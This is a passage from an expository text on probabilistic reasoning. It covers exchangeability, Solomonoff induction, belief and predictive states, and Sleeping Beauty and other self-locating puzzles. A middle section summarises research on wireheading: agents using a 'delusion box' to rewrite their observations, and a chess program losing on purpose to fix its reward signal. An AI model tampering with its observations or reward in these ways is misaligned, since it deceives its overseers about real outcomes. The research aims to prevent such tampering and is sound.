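If the spread is uniform, favouring no value of θ, the average is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. A particular sequence with 7 heads in 10 tosses has probability 7! × 3!/11!, or 1/1320. The same sequence followed by another head has probability 8! × 3!/12!, or 1/1980. Her credence that the next toss will land heads is the second probability divided by the first, or 8/12. In general, after k heads in n tosses, it is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

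An urn can give the same probabilities as the coin without any unknown chance. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same kind, and repeat. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the urn holds 12 balls, 8 of them marked "heads", so the next draw is heads with probability 8/12. A long run of heads from the coin is evidence about its fixed chance of heads, whereas each draw from the urn changes the odds of the next. But every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability under both processes, so someone who only wants forecasts doesn't have to decide between them.

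The series must be endless, or at least extendable without limit. If you draw both balls from an urn containing one red and one black, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2. These credences are exchangeable, but no probability distribution over chances can reproduce them, because independent draws with any fixed chance of red could give the same colour twice.

Someone who believes in chances can reply that exchangeability needs a reason. We treat the order of the tosses as irrelevant because we think the coin stays the same from one toss to the next, and we would stop treating it that way if we thought the coin was wearing down. This seems right about how people arrive at such credences, but it doesn't show that the credences need chances to make sense.

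The theorem also shows how much of the caretaker's hidden-state model we can recover from his forecasts. His credences about an endless series of readings are exchangeable, and the only spread that fits them puts 0.2 on a 0.9 chance of "cold" and 0.8 on a 0.1 chance. These are the numbers in his original model, but we can't tell from them which of the two conditions corresponds to the building being cold.

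### Solomonoff induction

Exchangeable credences are useless for a history such as 0101010101, where the pattern is all in the order. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for any sequence that a computer could produce. Each program is a hypothesis about where the observations come from, and shorter programs get more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give one version as

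weight of a history x = sum of 2^(−length of p in bits), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next digit, the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match the history and compares the weights of the rest. Suppose there were only three programs. The first is 2 bits long and prints zeros for ever. The second is 3 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1. The third is 5 bits long and prints 0101 followed by ones. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The zeros program starts with the largest weight, but the first 1 eliminates it. After 0101, the second program would print 0 and the third would print 1, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/32), or 0.8. Another 0 would then eliminate the third program.

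The real sum includes infinitely many programs, and no computer can calculate it exactly, although one can approach it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The weights also depend on the programming language. In Wyeth and Hutter's other version, the hypotheses are probability distributions over sequences, each with a positive weight, so the method can handle random processes as well as fixed patterns. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

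The agent's forecasts depend only on the programs' output. If two programs always print the same thing, no evidence will change the ratio of their weights, however different their workings are. One could still see each program as a little world with hidden workings. For example, a program might simulate the planets and print what a telescope records, which raises the separate problem of how it picks out those records from everything else it simulates.

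In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) draws a much bolder conclusion from the same mathematics. He drops the external world from the foundations of physics and starts with the *observer state*, a string of binary digits that records everything an observer currently perceives and remembers. His one postulate is that a version of Solomonoff's probabilities gives the chance of each next state given the present one. He means these as real chances, which apply even to an insect that has no beliefs about the future. He proves that, in the long run, it will appear to observers that they live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. So starting from observations doesn't rule out talking about a world. But the result concerns the long-run limit, and Müller finds extreme cases in which the agreement between observers breaks down. A modeller can use Solomonoff's method for forecasting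 without accepting any of this as physics.

### Belief states and predictive states

Engineers face a smaller version of the same choice when they design a system that has to act on incomplete information. The standard hidden-state model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the hidden states, the probability of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and the probability of each observation. The agent keeps a *belief state*, its current credence in each hidden state, and updates it after every step, so it doesn't need to remember its whole history.

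Suppose a cold building stays cold overnight, but a warm one turns cold with probability 0.1. If the caretaker's credence in "cold" is 0.2 in the evening, it should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 by morning, before he looks at the gauge. If the gauge then reads "cold", he multiplies his credence in each state by the chance of that reading in that state, which gives 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252 for cold and 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 for warm. He divides the first product by the sum of the two to get his new credence in "cold", 0.252/0.324, or about 0.78.

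A *predictive state representation* uses predictions of future observations in place of hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) defines a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, and the test's prediction as the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The agent stores the predictions for a few well-chosen tests and calculates all the others from them.

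The caretaker's original building, which doesn't change overnight, is small enough to work through. His only action is to read the gauge, so a test is a sequence of readings. Each row of the table gives his predictions after a different history.

| Readings so far | Next is "cold" | Next is "warm" | Next two are "cold", "cold" | Next two are "cold", "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.170 | 0.090 |
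| "cold" | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0.564 | 0.090 |
| "warm" | 0.122 | 0.878 | 0.032 | 0.090 |
| "cold", "cold" | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.772 | 0.090 |

The last column is always 0.09, because "cold" then "warm" has probability 0.9 × 0.1 in a cold building and 0.1 × 0.9 in a warm one. The column before it is always the first column minus 0.09. Since the first two columns add up to 1, we can get 0.09 by multiplying each of them by 0.09 and adding the results. Both later columns are therefore fixed combinations of the first two, and so is the column for any longer test. The *rank* of the table is the number of columns needed to build all the others this way, which here is 2.

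The caretaker can therefore keep track of everything with a single number, the probability *p* that the next reading is "cold". It starts at 0.26, and he updates it as follows:

after "cold", p becomes (p − 0.09)/p

after "warm", p becomes 0.09/(1 − p)

Two "cold" readings take it from 0.26 to 0.654 and then 0.862, exactly as in the table. No building appears anywhere in these rules.

Littman and colleagues proved that the predictive version never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has states, if such a POMDP exists. The bound holds in the table because each row is an average, weighted by the belief state, of two rows, one for a building known to be cold and one for a building known to be warm. The table's rank therefore can't exceed 2. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, extended the table to all histories and all tests, and proved that a system has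 rank *k* exactly when a predictive model with *k* tests, combined by multiplying and adding as above, can reproduce it. They also cite a system of rank 3 that no hidden-state model with finitely many states can reproduce. The predictive model can reproduce more systems because its rules may contain negative weights, like the −0.09 above, while a hidden-state model's probabilities can't be negative.

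If the calculation doesn't have to be linear, a predictive model can be much smaller than a POMDP. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of *k* binary digits. The agent sees one digit at a time and can flip it or rotate the ring in either direction. A POMDP needs a state for every arrangement of the digits, so ten digits require 1,024 states, while a nonlinear predictive model requires 11 tests.

Littman and colleagues also hoped that predictive models would be easier to learn. The usual algorithms for learning a POMDP from data often get stuck on poor solutions unless they start close to a good one, perhaps because nothing in the data corresponds directly to a hidden state. A test, by contrast, is something the agent can try. But that paper left it to future work to show that this helps in practice.

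The rank can also be smaller than the number of hidden states, in which case the predictive model leaves out some information about those states. Suppose the caretaker's gauge is broken and reads "cold" half of the time whatever the temperature. Every row of the table is then the same, and the rank is 1. Nothing in the predictive model varies with the building's temperature, because no reading depends on it. The hidden-state model still includes a credence of 0.2 that the building is cold.

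### The taped gauge

The best reason to include hidden states is that agents care about them. The caretaker wants the building to be warm, and he cares about the gauge only as evidence about the building.

Suppose his working gauge has just read "cold", so his credence that the building is cold is 0.69. If the building stays cold overnight, the pipes will burst, a loss of 50. He can mend the furnace for 10, which is certain to warm the building, or spend 1 on tape to hold the gauge's needle at "warm". The table gives his expected losses, including what he spends. In the last column, the loss of 50 comes from a "cold" reading tonight instead of from a cold building.

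| Action | Expected loss if he cares about the building | Expected loss if he cares about the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mend the furnace | 10 | 15 |
| Tape the gauge | 35.6 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 34.6 | 32.7 |

If he cares about the building, he should mend the furnace. Taping the gauge is worse than doing nothing, because he pays for the tape and the pipes are just as likely to burst. If he cares about the reading, taping is by far the best choice. Mending has an expected loss of 15 in that column because a sound gauge would still read "cold" in a warm building 10% of the time. Both caretakers have the same credences, and the one who tapes the gauge does so expecting the pipes to burst.

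Values defined over observations can also favour mending the furnace if they cover future observations, because the caretaker will eventually see the water on the floor. This works only if he is still there to see it and can't avoid seeing it more easily than he can mend the furnace. But people also make wills to provide for grandchildren they will never meet, and we get their reasons wrong if we describe them as trying to bring about certain observations of their own.

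Values defined over states also need the right protocol. Once the gauge is taped, it reads "warm" whether the building is cold or warm, so the reading is not evidence about the temperature, and the credence in "cold" should stay at 0.69. A caretaker who left the tape out of his model would treat the reading as if the gauge worked. His credence in "cold" would drop to 0.2 after one "warm" reading and to 0.03 after two, so the tape would seem to him to have warmed the building. This is the same mistake as in the three prisoners problem, because he knew in advance which way the reading would move his credence.

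### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the same temptation in idealised artificial agents. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff's method, with its own actions as inputs to the programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The paper adds a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent that lets the agent rewrite its own observations, and examines which of four kinds of agent would use it.

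The first agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations and is never more than 1. It can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of *r*, Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box by the time its credence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − *r*). For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3, and the agent can raise its credence that far by exploring. The second agent's goal is defined by its observations, and the box can produce the observations that meet it sooner than acting on the world can. The third agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it sets the box to show something easy to predict.

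The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is higher the more possible environments its history rules out, and readings it has written itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent, if it already knew the true environment well enough to plan perfectly, would not use the box consistently. This agent's utility also depends only on its history, so values defined over what an agent observes don't always favour self-deception. But knowledge is an unusual goal, and an agent built to look after a furnace needs a different one. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove most of them.

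### Values computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that people usually avoid this trap because they judge how things are going by their mental model of the world. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are really all right. He proposed that an artificial agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history and then calculate utility from the states in that model.

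In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed sequence, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them comes out wrong. The agent can observe only two of the variables, and it gets a utility of 1 at each step if it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its two observations with any values. Once it has learned how the environment works, its utility is its credence that its guess is right, so it does better when it is well informed. If it overwrote its observations, it would miss the occasional errors in the sequence and guess less accurately, and Hibbard proves that it does not overwrite them.

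The agent has to learn its model, so the designer can only describe the variable in advance, for example as "the variable that is not observed" or "John Smith's health". The agent then looks for something in its model that fits. The method fails if nothing fits or if several things do. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in every environment and that he has shown it working only in examples. He also notes that in a fully predictable environment, the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned the rules. It would still gain nothing from deluding itself, but it would lose the motive that protected its observations in the example.

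Defining utility over states isn't enough by itself, because the state of the caretaker's building includes the gauge and any tape on it. A caretaker who cared about the gauge showing warm would still tape it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide each state into an *inner state* and whatever distortion the agent has introduced between the world and its senses. They prove that if utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no direct incentive to distort its observations. They also give a utility function over full states that strongly favours distorting them.

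Their main concern is an agent that has to learn what to value from a reward signal, which faces the same temptation in another form. Suppose a chess program has credence 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and credence 1/3 that losing is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the program should avoid it. But it could lose on purpose and fix the reward signal at 1. If it treats that signal as accurate, it will become certain that losing was worth 1, so it rates the plan highly. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions after which the agent expects the signal to have the same distribution as an undistorted one. In a toy simulation, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose to fix the signal at its maximum, while under most settings the restricted agent had only undistorted states to choose from.

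### Whole histories as the objects of value

A defender of observations can still reasonably reply that a history includes the agent's actions as well as its readings. After taping the gauge, the caretaker has the history "cold", tape, "warm", and after mending the furnace he may have "cold", mend, "warm". The readings are identical, but he knows which action he took. He could assign a loss of 35.6 to the first history and 10 to the second, and he would then mend the furnace even though his values don't refer to the state of the building.

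In principle, values over hidden states can always be converted into values over histories. If the value of each complete history is the expected value of the state given that history, every policy keeps the same expected value, so the agent makes the same choices. Hibbard's proposal already has this form. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility based on a learned model has to be a function of the entire history, because the model itself depends on the entire history. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so designers can use histories to specify any task they could specify using beliefs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI that uses utilities over histories instead of rewards.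 The utility has to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, if pressing a button is worth more the longer the agent waits, but never pressing it is worth nothing, then no policy is best.

But an observational model doesn't contain the values of the histories, so someone has to supply them. The caretaker who thinks the gauge is sound and the one who thinks it is wired backwards assign the same probability to every sequence of readings. Suppose both want to avoid burst pipes, and the gauge reads "warm". The first man's credence in "cold" is 0.03, so his expected loss from doing nothing is about 1.4 and he leaves the furnace alone. The second man's credence is 0.97, so his expected loss is about 48.6 and he pays to have the furnace mended. To value the history "warm", each has to decide what the reading means. They could then write down the value of every history and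 discard the hidden states, but they needed the hidden states to work out those values.

The same problem affects designers who train a system to predict its observations and then define rewards over its internal beliefs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two predictive models that are both 90% confident of the same thing, but one stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the second replaced it. The paper also warns that training a system only to predict gives it no incentive to represent progress on a task unless some possible future observation would reveal that progress. With the caretaker's broken gauge, such a system could predict every reading as well as possible without forming any belief about the building that a designer could reward.

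## Divide credence among the places the agent might occupy

Every world state in the table for the two caretakers contained both men, so dividing credence unequally between North and South would not have changed either man's credence that his own building was cold. The division matters much more when some possible worlds contain more people, or more moments, that could be "me, now" than others. An agent's credences about the world then depend on how she treats the places within it.

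### Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty volunteers for an experiment and knows all of its rules. On Sunday she goes to sleep, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

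Arnold Zuboff devised the problem and Robert Stalnaker named it. It became famous when Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that the answer is 1/3. David Lewis replied a year later that it is 1/2. Philosophers call the two camps *thirders* and *halfers*, and *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that the two sides still disagree.

On waking, Beauty has three centred possibilities to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Elga compares them in pairs. If she learns that the coin landed tails, she still can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should think them equally likely. If she learns instead that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it, and the coin is fair. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely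 as tails and Monday. So all three possibilities are equally likely, and her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Walleghem (2026) points out in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* that giving each possibility 1/3 just because they all feel the same gives the wrong credence when the coin is biased. If heads has probability 1/4, Elga's reasoning makes heads and Monday a third as likely as tails and Monday, so the credence in heads is 1/7, whereas dividing credence equally would still give 1/3.

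Lewis started from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. She was already certain that she would wake at least once, so in his view she learns nothing about the coin by waking, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. He divided the other half equally between the two tails wakings, giving each 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails and Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3.

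Lewis accepted this, although it means that if the toss is on Monday night, Beauty is 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. He said that learning "it is Monday" gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it yet. Most thirders find this hard to believe. So do the *double halfers*, who think that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday.

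### Four rules

These answers come from more general rules, two of which Nick Bostrom named. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers in your world. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you weight each world in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. In 2008, Christopher Meacham described a *compartmentalized* rule, under which you eliminate the worlds where nobody has your evidence, keep the original proportions among the rest, and then divide each world's credence among the places in it. Under Radford Neal's *full non-indexical conditioning* (2006), you conditionalize on the fact that *someone* has exactly your memories and perceptions, rather than on the fact that you have them.

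Each rule multiplies the original credence in a world by a factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The factors are

SSA: observers in the world who fit your evidence ÷ all observers in the world who belong to your reference class

SIA: observers in the world who fit your evidence

compartmentalized rule: 1 if at least one observer fits your evidence, 0 if none does

full non-indexical conditioning: chance that the world contains someone with exactly your experiences

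The *reference class* is the group you treat yourself as randomly drawn from. People normally combine all four rules with an equal division of credence among the observers in each world who fit.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people are created. On heads, one person wakes in room 1. On tails, nine people wake in rooms 1 to 9. Each person knows the setup but can't see the room number at first. The table gives the credence in heads before and after someone learns that she is in room 1. It also gives the matching figures for Beauty, counting each of her wakings as an observer.

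| Rule | Rooms: before she knows her room | Rooms: after "I am in room 1" | Beauty: on waking | Beauty: after "it is Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Compartmentalized rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | about 1/10 | 1/2 | about 1/3 | 1/2 |

On SSA, everyone in either world fits the evidence at first, so both factors are 1. After she learns that she is in room 1, the factor is 1 for heads and 1/9 for tails, and her credence in heads rises to 9/10. On SIA, the factors are 1 for heads and 9 for tails at first, and both are 1 once she knows her room. On the compartmentalized rule, both factors are always 1, because somebody is in room 1 however the coin lands.

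To apply Neal's rule, suppose any given person has a 1% chance of having exactly the agent's current experiences. The chance that at least one of nine people has them is about 8.6%, so her credence in heads is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.086), or about 0.104. Her credence approaches 1/10 as the experiences become more specific. If the nine people were exact duplicates, someone would be certain to have her experiences in either world, and her credence would be 1/2. The compartmentalized rule and Neal's are closer than they appear in the table, because the 1/2 in the compartmentalized row assumes people who are exactly alike until they see a number. If the modeller's world states describe everyone's experiences in full, and these vary at random, the two rules give the same credence in heads.

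The rooms example shows why it is so hard to find a rule that pleases everyone. Suppose an agent divides her credence in tails equally among the nine rooms and conditionalizes when she learns which one she is in. Learning that she is in room 1 removes eight-ninths of her credence in tails and none of her credence in heads, so it always multiplies the odds on heads by nine. Her credence in heads can therefore be 1/2 before she learns this or after, but not both. The compartmentalized rule allows both only because it returns to the original credences in the worlds and divides them again instead of conditionalizing on her location.

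### What Beauty learns by waking

Walleghem defends 1/3 by rejecting Lewis's premise that waking tells Beauty nothing relevant. She learns that she is awake *now*, when she could have been asleep. Suppose each waking lasts 8 hours. Over the 48 hours of the experiment, she is awake for 8 hours on heads and 16 on tails, so the probability that she is awake is 1/6 on heads and 1/3 on tails. Conditionalizing on being awake gives heads a credence of 1/3, however long each waking lasts. By the same reasoning, if Beauty realised in a dream that she was asleep, she should lean towards heads. If each waking lasted 23 hours, she would sleep for 25 hours on heads and 2 on tails, so her credence in heads would be 25/27, or about 0.93.

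A halfer can accept the calculation for someone other than Beauty. Walleghem introduces a visitor, Prince Probability, who doesn't know what day it is and opens Beauty's door at an arbitrary moment. He is twice as likely to find her awake on tails, so if he finds her awake, he should lower his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Walleghem thinks Beauty learns nothing about the coin from the visit. If the two ought to agree when they meet, this suggests her credence was already 1/3 before he came in.

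This is a good argument against Lewis's version of 1/2. The Prince is equally likely to arrive during any given waking, so a Beauty who conditionalizes from credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 will stay at 1/2 for heads. She will then disagree with him about the coin, although they seem to have the same information about it. But under the compartmentalized rule, Beauty conditionalizes only on the Prince arriving during *some* waking, which has probability 1/6 on heads and 1/3 on tails. She therefore treats his visit as evidence about the coin, moves from 1/2 to 1/3 when the door opens, and agrees with him from then on.

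The word "now" also causes difficulty, because the Prince picked his moment without knowing whether Beauty would be awake, whereas Beauty's "now" is always a moment when she is awake. Walleghem's variant with two identical labs makes this easier to see. On heads, only one of the labs contains a Beauty, and on tails, a copy of her is in the other. Beauty calls the lab she is in "Lab 2". Walleghem reasons that Lab 2 is certain to contain a Beauty on tails but has only a 1/2 chance of containing one on heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. But if she gives this name to whichever lab she finds herself in, "Lab 2" will contain a Beauty however the coin lands. The 1/2 chance is right if someone numbered the doors beforehand and she reads a 2 on hers, and in that case the compartmentalized rule also gives 1/3.

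A thirder can reply that Beauty should treat herself as someone who might have been at any of these places and times, including ones where nobody is awake. This would justify the calculation, but it is very close to SIA, so a halfer is unlikely to grant it. Walleghem does identify where the two sides disagree. Lewis's argument uses the fact that Beauty is awake at least once, which was certain on Sunday, while Walleghem's uses the fact that she is awake now. The rules differ on whether this second fact is evidence about the coin toss.

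### A new defence of 1/2

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends the halfers against several arguments for 1/3. Part of the motive comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a measurement happens to some copy of the observer. Critics have worried that, on this interpretation, Beauty's credence in heads would be 1/2 for a quantum coin but 1/3 for an ordinary one. Zhang argues that it should be 1/2 for both.

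Some thirders argue from frequencies. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there will be about 500 heads wakings and 1,000 tails wakings, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Zhang compares this to a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Over many rounds, about a third of the winnings come from heads, but this doesn't mean the coin lands heads a third of the time.

Berry Groisman made a similar comparison but thought that both answers were right. Suppose we put one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads, and two red balls whenever it lands tails. The probability of putting in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, but the probability of later drawing a green ball from the full box is 1/3. Groisman thought Beauty's question was more like the draw, and Zhang thinks it is more like the toss. Neither comparison seems to settle the matter. Nobody draws Beauty's waking from a box,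 as in Groisman's comparison, but she can wonder which waking this is, and that uncertainty has no counterpart in Zhang's comparison with the coins in someone's winnings.

Peter Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, lets Beauty give both answers. Her credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2, and her credence that it landed heads *and it is Monday* should be 1/3. These credences look incoherent, because Beauty knows while she is awake that either both claims are true or neither is. He replies that beliefs about the world are not a special case of centred beliefs, as David Lewis had supposed, so the two credences don't have to fit into a single table of credences. But Beauty then needs some other account of how they are related.

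Zhang takes up Marc Burock's objection to Elga's argument. If the coin is tossed on Monday night, Beauty learns that it hasn't been tossed yet when she learns that it is Monday. In the original version, where the toss is on Sunday, she doesn't learn this. So even if her credence in heads should be 1/2 when the coin is still untossed, it doesn't follow that it should be 1/2 in the original experiment after she learns that it is Monday. Zhang gives the original Beauty credences of 1/2 for heads and Monday and 1/4 for tails and Monday, which makes her credence in heads 2/3 once she learns the day.

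But these starting figures are the halfer answer, so they show only that this answer is consistent. The objection also has an awkward consequence for the version where the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night. Suppose that in this version Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Zhang accepts conditionalization and agrees that the two tails wakings are equally likely, so all three possibilities had the same credence before she learned the day. Her credence in heads on waking should therefore be 1/3. The answer would then depend on whether the toss was on Sunday or Monday night, although Beauty's wakings are the same either way.

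Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who considered a game in which a player tosses a coin up to twice and stops if the first toss lands heads. D'Alembert gave each of the three possible outcomes probability 1/3, although stopping after the first toss has probability 1/2 and the other two outcomes have 1/4 each. The comparison is less fair to Elga, who has an argument for each equality, than it would be to someone who gave Beauty's three possibilities equal credence just because there are three of them. The cases also differ in that only one of the two outcomes that begin with tails can happen in d'Alembert's game, whereas both wakings happen if Beauty's coin lands tails.

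### Coloured paper and two coins

In 2008, Michael Titelbaum added a seemingly irrelevant detail to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday. If the number is odd, he will show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the other way round. She sees the paper only on days when she wakes. The coin and the die have four equally likely combinations. If Beauty wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even number, because she would then see only blue. One of the three remaining combinations has heads, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees blue. Because the die has nothing to do with the coin, Titelbaum concludes that her credence should be 1/3 in the original problem too.

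Zhang replies that seeing red and seeing blue are not mutually exclusive, because on tails Beauty sees both. The probability that she sees red at some point is 3/4, and so is the probability that she sees blue. So although her credence in heads will be 1/3 whichever colour she sees, she can't infer from this that it should be 1/3 before she looks.

This is correct, but it doesn't leave the halfer with much. If Beauty's credence in heads drops to 1/3 when she sees a piece of coloured paper, almost anything else that varies from one waking to the next could have a similar effect, such as the number of birds she hears. Suppose that any given waking has a probability ε of including exactly the details of this one, independently of the others. By the compartmentalized rule, her credence in heads is then

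1/(3 − ε).

If ε is 1, so that all wakings are exactly alike, this is 1/2. If ε is 1/100, it is about 0.334. A double halfer who takes every detail into account will therefore agree with the thirders in nearly every experiment anyone could actually run. A halfer can avoid this by using SSA, which keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 when she sees red, but then she has to raise it to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

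Vincent Conitzer's (2015) example is a bigger problem for the compartmentalized rule. The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which day it is or which coin she is seeing. How confident should she be that the coins landed the same way up?

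The obvious answer is 1/2, but the compartmentalized rule gives 1/3 once she sees a coin. If she sees heads, the rule eliminates only the world in which both coins landed tails, because nobody sees heads there. Heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads remain, each with a credence of 1/3, so her credence that the coins match is 1/3. The same is true if she sees tails. Yet if she then learned whether it was Monday or Tuesday, and so which coin she was seeing, the rule would return her credence to 1/2. SIA and SSA both give 1/2 throughout, because heads-heads contains two wakings that show heads and the mixed worlds contain one each.

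A defender of the rule can answer as Zhang answered Titelbaum. "Beauty sees heads" and "Beauty sees tails" are both true in the mixed worlds, so it isn't contradictory for either one to lower the credence in a match. And given that at least one waking shows heads, the probability that the coins match is 1/3. This makes the rule coherent, but we would normally think Beauty has learned more than that, because she knows that the coin in front of her landed heads. Since the other coin is independent of it, a credence of 1/3 in a match is hard to accept.

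### The doomsday argument

SSA avoids Conitzer's problem but makes a person's position in history surprisingly informative. Suppose you have credence 1/2 that 200 billion people will ever live and credence 1/2 that 200 trillion will, and you then learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth. SSA treats you as a random member of everyone who ever lives, so the chance of having this birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the smaller world and 1 in 200 trillion in the larger. The odds therefore shift by a factor of 1,000 towards the smaller world, and your credence that humanity will end early rises from 0.5 to about 0.999. This is the *doomsday argument*, and it uses the same reasoning as the move from 1/2 to 9/10 on learning "I am in room 1".

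One could escape the argument by adopting SIA, which would have favoured the larger world by a factor of 1,000 before you learned your rank, cancelling the effect of learning it. Someone who wants to keep SSA can instead question the reference class. It isn't clear whether it should include earlier hominids, or descendants who are very different from us. If it includes only people with exactly your evidence, the argument fails. Both worlds contain someone who knows that he is roughly the 100 billionth person, and everyone in this class knows the same, so the factor is 1 in each world. SSA with the narrowest possible reference class is the same as the compartmentalized rule.

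But a class this narrow blocks inferences that most people want to make. Suppose 100 people wake in separate rooms. On one theory, 90 rooms are red and 10 are blue, and on a rival theory, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a red room. This looks like good evidence for the theory with 90 red rooms, and SSA with all 100 people in the class favours it by 9 to 1. With the narrow class, your observation is no evidence for either theory, because someone sees red on both. Bostrom therefore wanted a class of intermediate size but didn't say how to choose it.

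The choice of reference class also affects Sleeping Beauty. If the class contains only her own wakings in the experiment, her credence in heads is 1/2 under SSA. If it also contains 98 other moments of people's lives, her wakings make up 1/99 of the class on heads and 2/100 on tails, and her credence in heads is about 0.336. *Self-locating credences* (2018), an Oxford thesis, proposes a general definition of the reference class, under which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 throughout. SSA needs such a definition, because without one two people can both follow SSA and still disagree widely.

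### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA comes from a story by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the options to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. By SIA, the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely, because it contains a trillion times as many observers who could be us.

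Even running the experiment would hardly help. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, and the result favours the smaller universe. The philosopher should still think the larger one about a million times more likely, and conclude that the experiment went wrong. It seems absurd to learn so much about the universe from the mere fact that one exists.

A defender of SIA can point out that this is Elga's argument with larger numbers. If the experimenters wake Beauty a trillion times on tails and once on heads, Elga's two premises imply a credence in heads of about one in a trillion. To avoid this conclusion, we have to deny that the tails wakings are equally likely, or that Beauty, if she learns that it is Monday, should have a credence of 1/2 that a coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. Someone who accepts 1/3 in the original case needs a reason for rejecting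 one of these premises when there are more wakings.

SSA can also be presumptuous. Suppose the person in room 1 wakes first and knows where she is, and the other eight rooms will be filled only if a coin tossed tomorrow lands tails. On SSA, with all of these people in the reference class, she should be 90% confident that the coin will land heads. If tails would fill 999,999 other rooms instead, she should be almost certain of heads. As we saw with the rooms, an agent who divides her credence equally and conditionalizes has to depart from 1/2 either before or after learning her location, and the departure grows with the number of places. SIA at least gives her a credence of 1/2 in heads when she knows her location and the coin has not yet been tossed.

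This reply is weaker for the physicists than for the coin. A coin has a known chance of landing heads, which gives us a reason to insist on 1/2 once Beauty knows the day, but a physical theory has no such chance. It is only a stipulation of the story that the theories deserve equal credence apart from how many observers they contain, and someone could instead give very large universes a lower credence from the start.

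### Dr. Evil and indifference

All the rules so far divide the credence in a world equally among the observers in it who fit the evidence. Elga later defended this equal division with a story about Dr. Evil, who is safe in a battle station on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that they have made a duplicate of him who is having the same experiences, including reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, they will torture him.

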